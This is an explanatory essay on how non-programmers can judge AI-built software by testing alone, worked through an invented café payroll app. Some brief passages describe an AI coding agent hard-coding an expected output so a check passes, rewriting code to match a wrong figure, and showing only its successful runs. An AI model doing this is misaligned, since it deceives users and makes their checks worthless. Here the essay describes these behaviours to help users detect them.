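# How non-experts can validly accept software they could not have written themselves

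## What it means to accept software you cannot read

Accepting a piece of software means deciding to rely on it for a stated use. Companies that buy software have long made that decision with help from engineers, and often with a contract that lists the tests the product must pass. AI systems can now write working software from a description in ordinary language, so people who have no engineers to ask face the same decision. Such a person is a *lay user*, someone who relies on a piece of software and knows its purpose but cannot read or write its code. The software's *builder* is whoever or whatever wrote it.

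A lay user cannot check software by reading it, and can only examine what goes in and what comes out. This is called a *black-box check*. Some black-box checks give good reason to rely on the software. Others would give the same result even if the software were badly wrong, so they provide little more than a feeling of safety.

### A café's pay app

Suppose a café owner pays her staff £12 an hour for the first 40 hours in a week and £18 an hour after that. Someone who works 45 hours earns 40 × £12 + 5 × £18 = £570. The owner has been doing these sums on paper. She asks an AI to build an app in which staff enter their shifts and see what they will earn.

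The owner gets a *program*, a set of instructions that a computer carries out. The instructions are written as *code*, text in a programming language, and somewhere in that text a line multiplies hours by a rate. She never looks at the code. She sees the *user interface*, the screens with boxes for start and finish times and a button that shows the week's pay. The app also keeps *stored data*, in this case the record of who worked when. That record probably sits on a *server*, a computer elsewhere that every worker's phone connects to over the internet. Much of the program runs there too, so a good deal of what the app does never appears on a screen.

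A screen can look finished with nothing behind it, so its appearance is weak evidence that the software works. In *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, a talk about the coding agent that Replit makes for non-technical users, Catasta (2025) uses "painted doors" to mean buttons connected to nothing and screens that show made-up data instead of real records. Replit found that more than 30% of individual features were broken when its agent first connected them, and that almost every application had at least one broken feature. Catasta gave no sample size, and the figures describe software before the agent had tested and repaired it.

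A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, entering 45 hours should give £570. A *specification* is a written statement of what the software must do, in ordinary or formal language. The owner's message to the AI, which includes the pay rule, is already a rough specification. Her *intent* is everything she wants the software to do, including what she left out of the message because it didn't occur to her that it needed saying.

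The builder in this example is an *AI coding agent*, a system that uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to plan software and to write, run, test and correct the code, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Most such agents are designed for users who can judge their work. Catasta compared them to a car with driver assistance, which needs a licensed driver ready to take over. Replit was aiming for something like a driverless taxi, whose passenger sits in the back and cannot take over. The user would decide what the software should do, and the agent would decide how.

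The owner tries her new app with a week of five nine-hour days, and it shows £570, as it should. It has three faults that she does not know about:

- It drops any hours worked after midnight.
- It may apply overtime by the day instead of by the week.
- It lets one worker see another's pay.

The café is invented, but real people are in its owner's position. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) recounts how a non-programmer wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's AI Studio build it, tested the result and got its bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The study concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes, but that non-programmers who use it well can get the apps they need without expert help. One app, judged by the person who commissioned it, shows that this can happen, but not how often, or how many faults like the midnight one remained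 when testing stopped.

### Vibe coding

The popular name for this way of making software is *vibe coding*. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer and a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025, describing a style of work in which one can "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the AI proposed without reading it and pasted error messages back without comment. When a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

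The term then spread well beyond weekend projects. Collins Dictionary made it its Word of the Year for 2025, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that many people now apply it to any software development done by talking to an AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the website of the software engineer Martin Fowler, keeps the narrower sense of telling an AI what to build, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at any of the code. The entry uses a different term, "agentic programming", for when programmers let an AI write all the code but still review it.

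The narrow sense is the useful one here because it is the only kind of AI-assisted programming open to a lay user. Karpathy chose not to read the code, but unlike the café owner, he could have read it if the project had become important or a bug had been hard to fix. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a 2026 paper on competence in AI-assisted development, describes two main ways of checking generated code, running it and reading it, and the café owner can only run it.

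This limits what she can take from research on vibe coding, much of which has studied programmers. In *Vibe coding*, the first empirical study of the practice, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which people thought aloud as they worked. They had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers, but none of their recordings showed anyone without programming expertise. They found that vibe coding changes where expertise is needed but does not remove the need for it. Their programmers scanned the AI's code quickly, judged when to step in by hand, and came to trust the tool through repeated checking. A lay user can copy the repeated checking but cannot scan the code or judge when to step in. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, likewise found that awareness of the risks was widespread but that the ability to verify depended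 on experience.

### Trust, verification, validation and acceptance

When someone says an app "works", they may mean that they *trust* its builder, that a check showed it meets its specification (*verification*), that a check showed it serves its intended purpose (*validation*), or that they have decided to rely on it for some use (*acceptance*).

Engineers have long distinguished two kinds of check. Course slides from UC Irvine, drawing on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, define them by the questions they answer, which are "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The formal definition on the same slides ties validation to the software's requirements, which would bring it very close to verification. The validation question is a better guide for a lay user, since the requirements themselves may be wrong.

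A program can match the wording of a request without doing what the person meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both programs fit the request as worded, but only one does what the person meant, and nothing in the code shows which.

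In the café example, each of the four can hold without the others. Suppose the owner trusts the agent because her brother has run his shop for a year, without trouble, on an app from the same agent. Her trust may be reasonable even though the pay app loses the hours worked after midnight.

Suppose the agent fixes that fault, and a thorough check shows that the app does everything she asked for in her message. She did not mention who may see whose wages, so an app that shows everyone's pay to everyone would meet her specification, but she would be appalled by it. Verification can therefore succeed where validation fails. The reverse is also possible, though less common. If she had typed £81 for the overtime rate when she meant £18, an app that used £18 would violate her specification but do what she wanted.

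Unlike the other three, acceptance is a decision about use. The owner may distrust the agent and know about the midnight fault, yet still sensibly accept the app for drafting the week's wages if she checks the draft against the rota before she pays anyone. She may also turn down an app with no known faults because she would have no one to call if it stopped working on payday. To accept software is therefore to judge that any defects it may have are tolerable in this use. There is little research on how people reach that judgement. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) lists "the moment of acceptance itself" among the things that remain unexamined.

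How much checking is enough depends on what happens if the software is wrong. If an app for a party quiz adds up the scores wrong, somebody complains and the host counts again. A payroll error takes money every week from people who may not notice. A single wrong number from a drug-dose calculator can injure a patient before anyone has reason to doubt the software. Twenty correct answers out of twenty could therefore be enough evidence to accept the quiz app but far too little to accept the calculator.

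Regulators reason in much the same way. In *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration asks medical device makers to establish confidence that software is "fit for its intended use", with no more effort than the risk warrants. One of its examples shows how the checks needed for an ordinary spreadsheet depend on its use. A manufacturer that only records times and temperatures in it may need no checks beyond assessing the vendor and setting the program up properly. If the manufacturer adds its own formula to calculate whether the process is performing well, the spreadsheet might need further validation.

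In another pair of FDA examples, a system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person inspects the materials before use, the FDA does not class the feature as high-risk, since that person should catch a mix-up. If the system also does the inspection, the feature is high-risk. The guidance covers software in device factories and their quality records, so it would not govern a café's payroll or a dose calculator sold as a medical device, but the same reasoning applies. An owner who compares every draft payroll with the rota can accept a less reliable app than an owner who lets the app pay wages unattended. The FDA also tells manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, whether or not they are likely, and a shift that runs past midnight is foreseeable in a café that sometimes closes late.

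### Three answers now on offer

**One approach is to let tests decide.** Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, applies to AI-written code Alan Turing's idea that one may judge a machine by a sufficiently rigorous test without knowing how it thinks. On this view, nobody needs to read the code if the tests are good enough. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that a team at the software company StrongDM follows the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" and judges its software by realistic scenarios, often kept where the coding agents cannot rewrite them. Both approaches depend on the quality of the tests. Roy reports more than 1,094 changes to two working systems with no detected case of a change breaking something that had worked, but the project relied on its own checks to detect such cases. Roy also reports a feature that failed completely while 38 tests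 passed. Both projects had engineers to design the testing, which the café owner does not. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that giving up human review also upsets the usual ways of assigning legal responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

**The user can approve a specification and let machines check the code against it.** In the approach Lahiri sets out, an AI turns the user's informal request into precise statements, and the user confirms that they express what was meant. Other software then tests the code against them or, in the most demanding version, proves that the code obeys them. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every possible input. The weak point is the user's approval. Lahiri says explicitly that only the user can judge whether a specification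 is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. If the owner approves a specification that doesn't mention privacy, she may get an app that provably meets it but still shows everyone's wages to everyone.

**A non-expert can involve someone who can read the code.** Fowler's site recommends vibe coding mainly for disposable software with a small audience, and *Vibe Coding* warns that complex, widely used or consequential code "should not be forgotten about". *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that the experienced developers it observed planned new features themselves or revised the AI's plans, and reviewed the output meticulously. It concluded that non-professionals would probably struggle to build complex software by vibes alone with the tools of 2025, but allowed that better models may change this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be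 Lights-off?* (2026), which asks whether AI reviewers could replace human ones, observes that people cannot review code as fast as agents now produce it, and that human reviewers' comments can miss valid points. A programmer whom the café owner hired for an afternoon might well find the line that cuts a shift off at midnight, but would have to ask her whether overtime should be calculated by the day or by the week.

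## When a passed check is evidence

An owner who hires no programmer has only her own checks to go on, and she will probably reason that she may rely on the app because it passed them. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of computer science, observed that testing can show a program to be incorrect but never correct. A University of Washington lecturer answers that this is accurate but largely immaterial, because the purpose of testing is to build confidence. Whether a passed check should build confidence depends on premises that the owner's argument leaves out.

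### The argument in full

With the missing premises supplied, the argument runs like this:

1. The inputs she tried resemble those the app will meet in real use.
2. She would have recognised a wrong output.
3. Everything that matters to her shows in the outputs she examined.
4. The builder did not shape the app to fit her check.
5. The app, and the way she uses it, will stay as they were.
6. The app passed, so she may rely on it.

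Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. If one is false, the harm depends on which one.

Her test week had five nine-hour days, and every shift ended before midnight. The café sometimes closes late, so the inputs did not resemble real use. She can fix this by limiting her claim to day shifts. The pass is still some evidence about those, so she might use the app for them and work out the late shifts by hand.

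Failing to recognise a wrong output does more damage. Someone who works 37 hours and 50 minutes at £12 an hour has earned £454. An app that misreads the time as 37.5 hours shows £450, which looks just as plausible. If the owner accepts the figure at a glance, she has recorded a pass for a wrong answer. A hundred more passes of the same kind would add no evidence that the app is correct.

Checking the outputs also misses faults that don't affect them. Every pay figure could be right while each worker can look up everyone else's wages, and she would not find out unless she logged in as one of her staff. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends stating explicitly what one is claiming, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "It works" is too vague to check, but her test week can provide evidence about a narrower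 claim, such as "It calculates weekly pay correctly for shifts that end before midnight", which plainly does not cover privacy.

If she told the agent that 45 hours must come to £570, the agent could have written a line that returns £570 for exactly that entry. The app would then pass even if the rest of the code were wrong. A pass that was good evidence can also go out of date, either because the agent updates the app or because the café starts opening late on Fridays. Opening late doesn't change the code, but the old evidence doesn't cover the new use.

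Even if she were 90% sure of each of the five premises, the chance that all five hold would be only 59%, assuming they are independent.

### Severe checks

The £570 test has a worse flaw than its lack of late shifts. It cannot detect an app that wrongly pays overtime by the day, at £18 for every hour beyond eight. Such an app pays 8 × £12 + 1 × £18 = £114 for each nine-hour day, so five of them still come to the correct £570. If the owner feels safer after this test, she has *false confidence*, meaning confidence raised by a check that defective software would have passed just as easily. A week of four ten-hour days would have exposed the error, because the correct weekly rule gives £480 and the daily rule gives £528.

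A *severe check* is one that would probably have failed if the software had the defect in question. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper held that a hypothesis earns credit only by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Deborah Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025) requires both that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. The owner's £570 agrees with the claim that the app pays overtime by the week, but the figure would have been the same if the claim were false. Mayo (2004) applies the idea to errors, arguing that not finding an error is a good indication of its absence only if the test would very probably have detected it if it were there.

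A check is therefore severe only against particular defects. The same £570 is a severe check against an app that omits overtime altogether, since that app would have shown £540. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers object that Mayo's formal requirement leaves out this comparison with rival hypotheses. Their example is the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is enough to support the claim if the only alternative is that all swans are black, but it is weak evidence if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white. Mayo instead concludes from the same example that ruling out one weak rival is not enough, because a single white swan does little to rule out the other ways the claim could be false.

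The café owner can list the ways the payroll app might plausibly be wrong and, for each, look for an input on which a correct app and one with that mistake would give different answers. She needs to understand payroll to do this, but not code. However, she can only list the mistakes she thinks of.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference that severity makes. Imagine 1,000 apps like hers, of which half have a serious defect, and a check that catches 90% of defective apps and never fails a sound one. It catches 450 of the 500 defective apps and lets 50 through, along with all 500 sound ones. Of the 550 apps that pass, 50 are defective, so an app that has passed still has a 9% chance of a serious defect. A check that catches only 10% lets 450 defective apps through. Now 450 of the 950 that pass are defective, which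 is 47%. The owner started at 50%, so she has learned almost nothing. In general, if *d* is the share of apps with a serious defect and *c* is the share of those that the check catches, then

chance of a defect after a pass = *d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)].

The starting chance of a serious defect also matters, and Catasta's findings on untested apps suggest it could be high. If nine in ten apps had a serious defect when checked, an app that passed the good check, which catches 90% of them, would also have a 47% chance of having a serious defect.

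Repeating a check helps less than it seems to. Passing twenty independent checks that each catch 10% of defects would lower the chance of a defect from 50% to 11%. But twenty ordinary weeks of day shifts are not independent checks. They all miss the midnight fault, so passing them leaves that fault as likely as it was before the first week.

Mayo would not use this calculation, because severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. It therefore needs no starting probability, which for the café's app would be a guess anyway. Mayo also objects that the usual Bayesian tests, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, do not account for how the data were selected. Suppose the agent runs fifty sample weeks and shows the owner the ten that came out right. These ten are almost no evidence that the app works, since a faulty app could easily get ten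 weeks right out of fifty. A careful Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by asking how probable it was that the agent would *show* her ten right answers, instead of how probable ten right answers were. The dispute matters little to a lay user, provided she finds out how the examples were chosen.

### Counting passes

When the owner tries many inputs, the number of passes can itself limit how often the app goes wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the app gets a randomly chosen shift wrong. The chance that it gets *n* such shifts right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large enough to make this less than 5%, an unbroken run of *n* passes would be surprising, and she can reject that value of *p* at 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies

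(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for samples of more than 30 cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Their advice is for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and may be tempted to think it does not happen.

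By this rule, 300 passes with no failures put the failure rate below about 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to put it below 1 in 10,000. Twenty correct answers, which might be enough for a party quiz app, rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The 95% refers to the procedure. If an app failed on 1% of shifts or more, at least 95% of runs of 300 random shifts would include a failure. So passing on 300 random shifts is a severe check of the claim that the app gets fewer than 1 shift in 100 wrong.

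The café's eight staff work forty shifts a week between them, so it takes under eight weeks to produce 300 shifts and more than fourteen years to produce 30,000. The owner could go faster by entering last year's rota, about 2,000 shifts whose pay she has already worked out on paper. If the app's figures matched hers for every shift, and hers were correct, the rule would give a limit of 0.15%.

These limits look more exact than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) covers how to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, and warns that different ways of expressing prior ignorance can give conflicting advice. After 300 passes, two standard ways give upper limits of about 1% and about 0.6%. The paper recommends using prior knowledge openly rather than trying to be conservative. For the owner, that would include the knowledge that newly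 built apps are often broken.

A more serious condition is that the shifts she tests must be a random sample of real use. An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) proposed using it to decide how to divide development and testing effort. The café's profile might be 93% ordinary day shifts, 6.5% split shifts and 0.5% shifts that cross midnight. If she tests only day shifts, three hundred passes give her no evidence about how the software handles the other 7%.

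Even a properly random sample can miss a rare case. If 1 shift in 200 crosses midnight, the chance that 50 random shifts include none is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%. With 300 shifts it is still 22%, and she would need about 600 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. This is consistent with the rule of three, because a fault that spoils only midnight shifts, but all of them, gives a failure rate of 0.5%, which is below the 1% limit that 300 passes support. But the overall failure rate doesn't show how the failures are spread among workers. If one worker always closes up on late nights, the app may underpay that worker every time, while the owner truthfully says that it gets more than 99% of shifts right.

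### Choosing the awkward cases

The owner can enter a midnight shift on purpose, and one is enough to expose a fault that occurs with every such shift. If the app passes, however, the rule of three doesn't apply to the owner's chosen inputs as a group, because inputs picked for their awkwardness are not a random sample of real use.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) examines the professional version of this practice. In *partition testing*, a tester sorts the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, then tries one or a few from each. Hamlet and Taylor used simulations to compare this with drawing the same number of inputs at random, and found surprisingly little difference. In one case with 25 classes, partition testing found at least one failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. When they varied the model's assumptions,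 random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

Partition testing did much better than random testing only when it sent more tests to places where failures were likely. One experiment used 24 classes that random inputs seldom reached. For programs with low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each of these classes had at least a 1-in-100 chance that all its inputs would fail. When that chance fell to 1 in 1,000, random testing did significantly better. Random inputs would also seldom include a midnight shift, and anyone who has run a late-closing café has good reason to suspect that the software might fail on one.

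Hamlet and Taylor mainly objected to what testers conclude when no test fails. One passing test in each of 100 classes of input gives high confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 25. For 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million passes on inputs drawn from real use, and choosing classes cleverly cannot make up for running fewer tests. They also warned that once the builder has corrected the faults exposed by a set of awkward inputs, there is no reason to think that passing those same inputs tells a tester anything more.

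They still wanted testers to use awkward cases, which they thought were the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of the program that have caused trouble before, were changed late, or make a designer uneasy. The café owner cannot see these parts, but she knows which features broke before and which ones she asked for at the last minute.

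*Property-based testing is not the same as partition testing* (2021) defends a newer technique, in which a machine generates many inputs and checks a rule on each. It describes the 1990 conclusion as fairly intuitive but hardly an argument against generated inputs, since that conclusion was only about partition testing. That seems right, and generation can supply the large numbers of inputs that Hamlet and Taylor found missing. But the inputs still have to resemble real use before anyone can estimate a failure rate from the passes.

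Partition testing is provably at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if the tester gives each class a number of tests in proportion to its share of real use and draws them at random within the class. But midnight shifts are 1 in 200, so a strictly proportional test includes one for every 199 others, which is little help to someone who plans to enter fifty. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* points out that the more analysis a tool does to choose effective inputs, the more time it needs, and a cruder method could spend that time running more tests.

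The café owner can meet both aims by keeping separate counts. Suppose she enters thirty varied midnight shifts and all thirty come out right. By the rule of three, the app gets fewer than about 10% of midnight shifts wrong. Since these make up 0.5% of all shifts, they can add at most about 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives general formulas of this kind, combining random test results with the frequency of different inputs and prior assumptions about the software.

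### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

An owner who would tolerate one wrong payslip in a thousand needs the software to pass about 3,000 randomly chosen tests. A dose calculator that must be wrong less than once in a million uses needs to pass about three million. Some systems must be even more reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to show that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. A single copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once, and ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years.

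They also tried a shortcut, recording how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and then extending the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli were writing about flight computers, which may handle ten or more inputs a second. Their formula gives much shorter test times for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years shrink to 16 days. For a weekly payroll tested at the same speed, the figure is about ten weeks. Those ten weeks would produce some 60 million payslips, however, and a person or program would have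 to judge whether each was right. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

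*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is 50%. To be 95% sure of the next four weeks, the café owner would need 76 weeks without a failure. Someone with strong prior reasons for confidence can do better, but then the confidence comes mostly from those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure must almost believe, before testing, that the software will run that long.

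A builder's short record of success supplies only weak prior reasons to trust the next program. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects, and one knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The owner whose brother has had one good app from the same agent gets 2/3, assuming that his shop's app and her payroll are the same sort of job. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could measure such similarity. They also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such faults are nearly impossible to find by waiting for them to cause errors, but a program may contain a great many.

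Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. As the number of tests stopped being the obstacle, other doubts became more important, such as whether the *oracle*, the means of telling whether an output is right, could be trusted. They also rejected a reading of their work in which testing can never support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore likewise argues that putting a number on reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

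According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. A few thousand passed random tests may still be plenty for payroll software if the owner checks its output before paying anyone.

### Measuring a check by planting faults

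The Bayesian calculation needs a catch rate, and the owner doesn't yet know hers. She can estimate it by having someone put faults into the app and seeing what fraction her check finds. Engineers call this *fault seeding*.

To test her check without reading code, she could ask a hired programmer, or an AI agent other than the builder, to make twenty copies of the app, each with one fault, and keep them separate from her real wage records. The programmer or agent also lists an input that exposes each fault. She leaves the list unopened until she has run her usual check on every copy. Then, for each copy that passed, she enters the listed input to confirm that the result is wrong. Otherwise, she might count a change that doesn't affect what the app does as a fault her check missed.

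Suppose a non-expert's check finds 12 of 20 planted faults, along with 6 real ones. If it catches real faults at the same 60% rate, the software had about 10 of them, and about 4 remain undetected. If the check had found no real faults, Bayes' rule with the same 60% rate would lower a 50% chance of a serious defect to 29%.

Twenty planted faults is a small sample. Finding 12 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78% for the true catch rate, so between about two and nearly ten real faults could remain. The estimate also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If her check catches real faults only half as often, the 6 she found are 30% of the total, and 14 remain.

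Most of the evidence on that assumption comes from *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, to see whether the programmers' tests detect them. Each changed version is a *mutant*. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) defines the *mutation score* as the share of mutants that the tests detect, leaving out mutants that behave exactly like the original. The paper adds that the score measures how good the tests are only if the mutants' defects are as close as possible to real ones.

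Researchers disagree about how close they come. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises the earlier comparisons. In the first, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse found that mutants and real faults produced quite similar errors and failures. Andrews and colleagues found that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults, but faults planted by hand can make the tests look worse than they are. If that held for the café, the owner's real catch rate would be higher than 60% and fewer than four faults would remain.

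*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports contrary evidence from Papadakis and colleagues. A large set of tests tends to detect more mutants and more real faults simply because it is large. Once Papadakis and colleagues controlled for size, the correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection was weak. So if the owner finds that a long check catches more planted faults than a short one, length alone may be the reason. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* also shows how much a score can depend on which mutants are counted. One set of tests scored 26% when the count included mutants in code that the tests never ran, and 41% when it left them out. The owner should count planted faults behind screens that her check never opens, because real faults may be there too.

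Small changes to existing code also do a poor job of imitating things the builder left out. Hamlet and Taylor, citing earlier work, describe "missing logic" as the most common programming mistake. Someone planting bugs can imitate some of it by deleting a rule, such as the one that splits a shift at midnight, but they can't delete a privacy rule that the app never had.

AI systems can now plant subtler faults than the older tools could. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes two measures of how closely such faults resemble real ones: whether the tests that expose a real bug also detect the planted faults, and what proportion of the planted faults are linked to real bugs in this way. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, 2026) describes giving a language model the existing tests and having it write faults that would get past them. A fault counted as verified if the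 faulty program passed every existing test but failed a more extensive set. The paper reports verified fault rates of 87.7% and 79.1% on two collections of programming problems.

The café owner could use an AI planter in either way, but she should not mix up the results. To estimate her catch rate, she should hide her check from the planter and ask for the kinds of mistake that payroll apps really make. To find gaps in her check, she should show it to the planter and ask for faults that it would miss. If all her test shifts end by six o'clock, the planter will probably break the handling of midnight, and she would then know to add a late shift. But she could learn very little about how many real faults remain from a low score against a planter that had read her check.

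## Recognising a wrong result

Planting faults in the pay app measures the owner's check only if she can tell a wrong payslip from a right one. Counting passes has the same weakness. Three hundred correct shifts put the failure rate below about 1%, but it was the owner who called them correct. Suppose she recognises only a share *s* of the wrong figures she sees. The chance that a shift produces a failure she notices is then *p* × *s* instead of *p*, and the rule of three becomes

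*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *s*).

If she spots half of all wrong figures, her 300 passes support an upper limit of 2% on the rate of wrong figures. If she never spots a certain kind of error, the passes put no limit on how often it occurs.

### The oracle problem

A tester needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is right. The difficulty of getting one is called the *oracle problem*. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described it in "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982), when most writing on testing assumed that testers could recognise a correct output. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if it has one in theory but using it would take too much effort. She also pointed out that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one.

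*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a rule that accepts or rejects what a program does, though it may give no verdict on some inputs. The paper compares it with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, so the owner's check is unsound when she accepts £450 for a week worth £454. An oracle is *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, so her check is incomplete when she rejects a correct £570 because she forgot about overtime.

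*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses plainer names for the two mistakes, "the miss" and "the false alarm", and treats every oracle as a rule of thumb that sometimes leads to the wrong decision. A miss costs a worker money. A false alarm can also do harm, because an AI agent that is told a correct figure is wrong may well change the code until it produces the figure the owner asked for.

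Software engineers can get around the problem by comparing outputs with a formal specification or with an earlier version of the program. Some failures can be recognised without a specification, because a crash is nearly always a fault whatever the program is for. A lay user can use this last kind of oracle as well as anyone, and it does catch problems. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of the web applications examined had failures or anomalies such as navigation problems. But this oracle won't catch a payslip that is £4 short, because the program doesn't crash. Of the 694 publications on oracles that Barr and colleagues collected from 1978 to 2012, only 56 dealt with having no automated oracle, which is the café owner's position.

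### How hard an output is to judge

Anyone who knows the café would immediately reject a week's pay of £5,700, or wages for someone who spent the week on holiday. This kind of check is very likely to catch errors that large, but not smaller ones. If the app drops the hour after midnight from one late shift, a worker who should get £420 gets £408, and both amounts look like a normal week's pay.

To catch the missing £12, the owner has to work the week out herself. She has done this on paper for years, but it is slow. If an irregular week takes her five minutes, 300 of them take 25 hours. Researchers call this effort the *human oracle cost*, and Barr and colleagues describe two ways to reduce it: judging fewer examples and making each one easier to judge.

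People can judge a program's output more easily when the inputs are familiar. In a study by Afshan and colleagues, cited by Barr and colleagues, people judging text-processing programs were quicker and more accurate when the test inputs looked like real language than when they were arbitrary machine-generated strings. The owner can therefore test the app with her actual staff's names and shift patterns, using whole hours where possible. She can see at a glance that four ten-hour days make 40 hours, but she would need a calculator for four days of 9 hours 47 minutes. Some tests still need to include minutes, because an app that treats 50 minutes as half an hour would give correct pay for every whole-hour shift. A few are enough to check how the app converts minutes, so the other tests can use whole hours.

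Other outputs are impossible for her to judge, however long she spends. Suppose she asks the agent to add a feature that finds the cheapest rota for next week. With 40 shifts and eight staff, there are 8⁴⁰ possible rotas, more than a billion billion billion billion. She can see at once that a rota is wrong if it puts a student on a shift during lectures, and she can prove that it isn't the cheapest if she finds a cheaper one. But if she looks for an hour and doesn't find one, she has learned very little. She can still check rules that any acceptable rota must obey, such as that nobody works two shifts at once, but a rota can obey them all without being the cheapest.

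Sometimes the owner can't tell whether a result is wrong because she hasn't decided what she wants. For example, a worker's shift runs from eight on Sunday evening to two on Monday morning, and he has already worked 40 hours by midnight. The last two hours pay £36 if they count as overtime in the old week, and £24 if they belong to a new week with no overtime. Neither figure is wrong until she decides which week those hours belong to. The example is worth trying even though she has no answer to compare the result with, because it makes her choose a rule before the app applies one she hasn't considered.

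People who spot an error can't always prove it. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheets, describes a distinction between "Eureka" errors, which are easy to prove once someone has seen them, and "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to prove even then. A missing hour on a payslip is a Eureka error because anyone can check the payslip against the rota. If a waiter complains that the new feature keeps giving her the quiet shifts with poor tips, she may have found a fault or just been unlucky, so the owner could easily dismiss a true report.

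### Examples that separate rival readings

Working out each answer takes time, so the owner should choose inputs for which different readings of her request give different answers. Her week of five nine-hour days paid £570 whether the app counted overtime by the week or by the day, but a week of four ten-hour days paid different amounts under the two methods. Some algebra shows why, and how to find other useful weeks.

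Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the hours worked on each day. The overtime hours under each rule are

weekly: *W* = max(0, total hours − 40)

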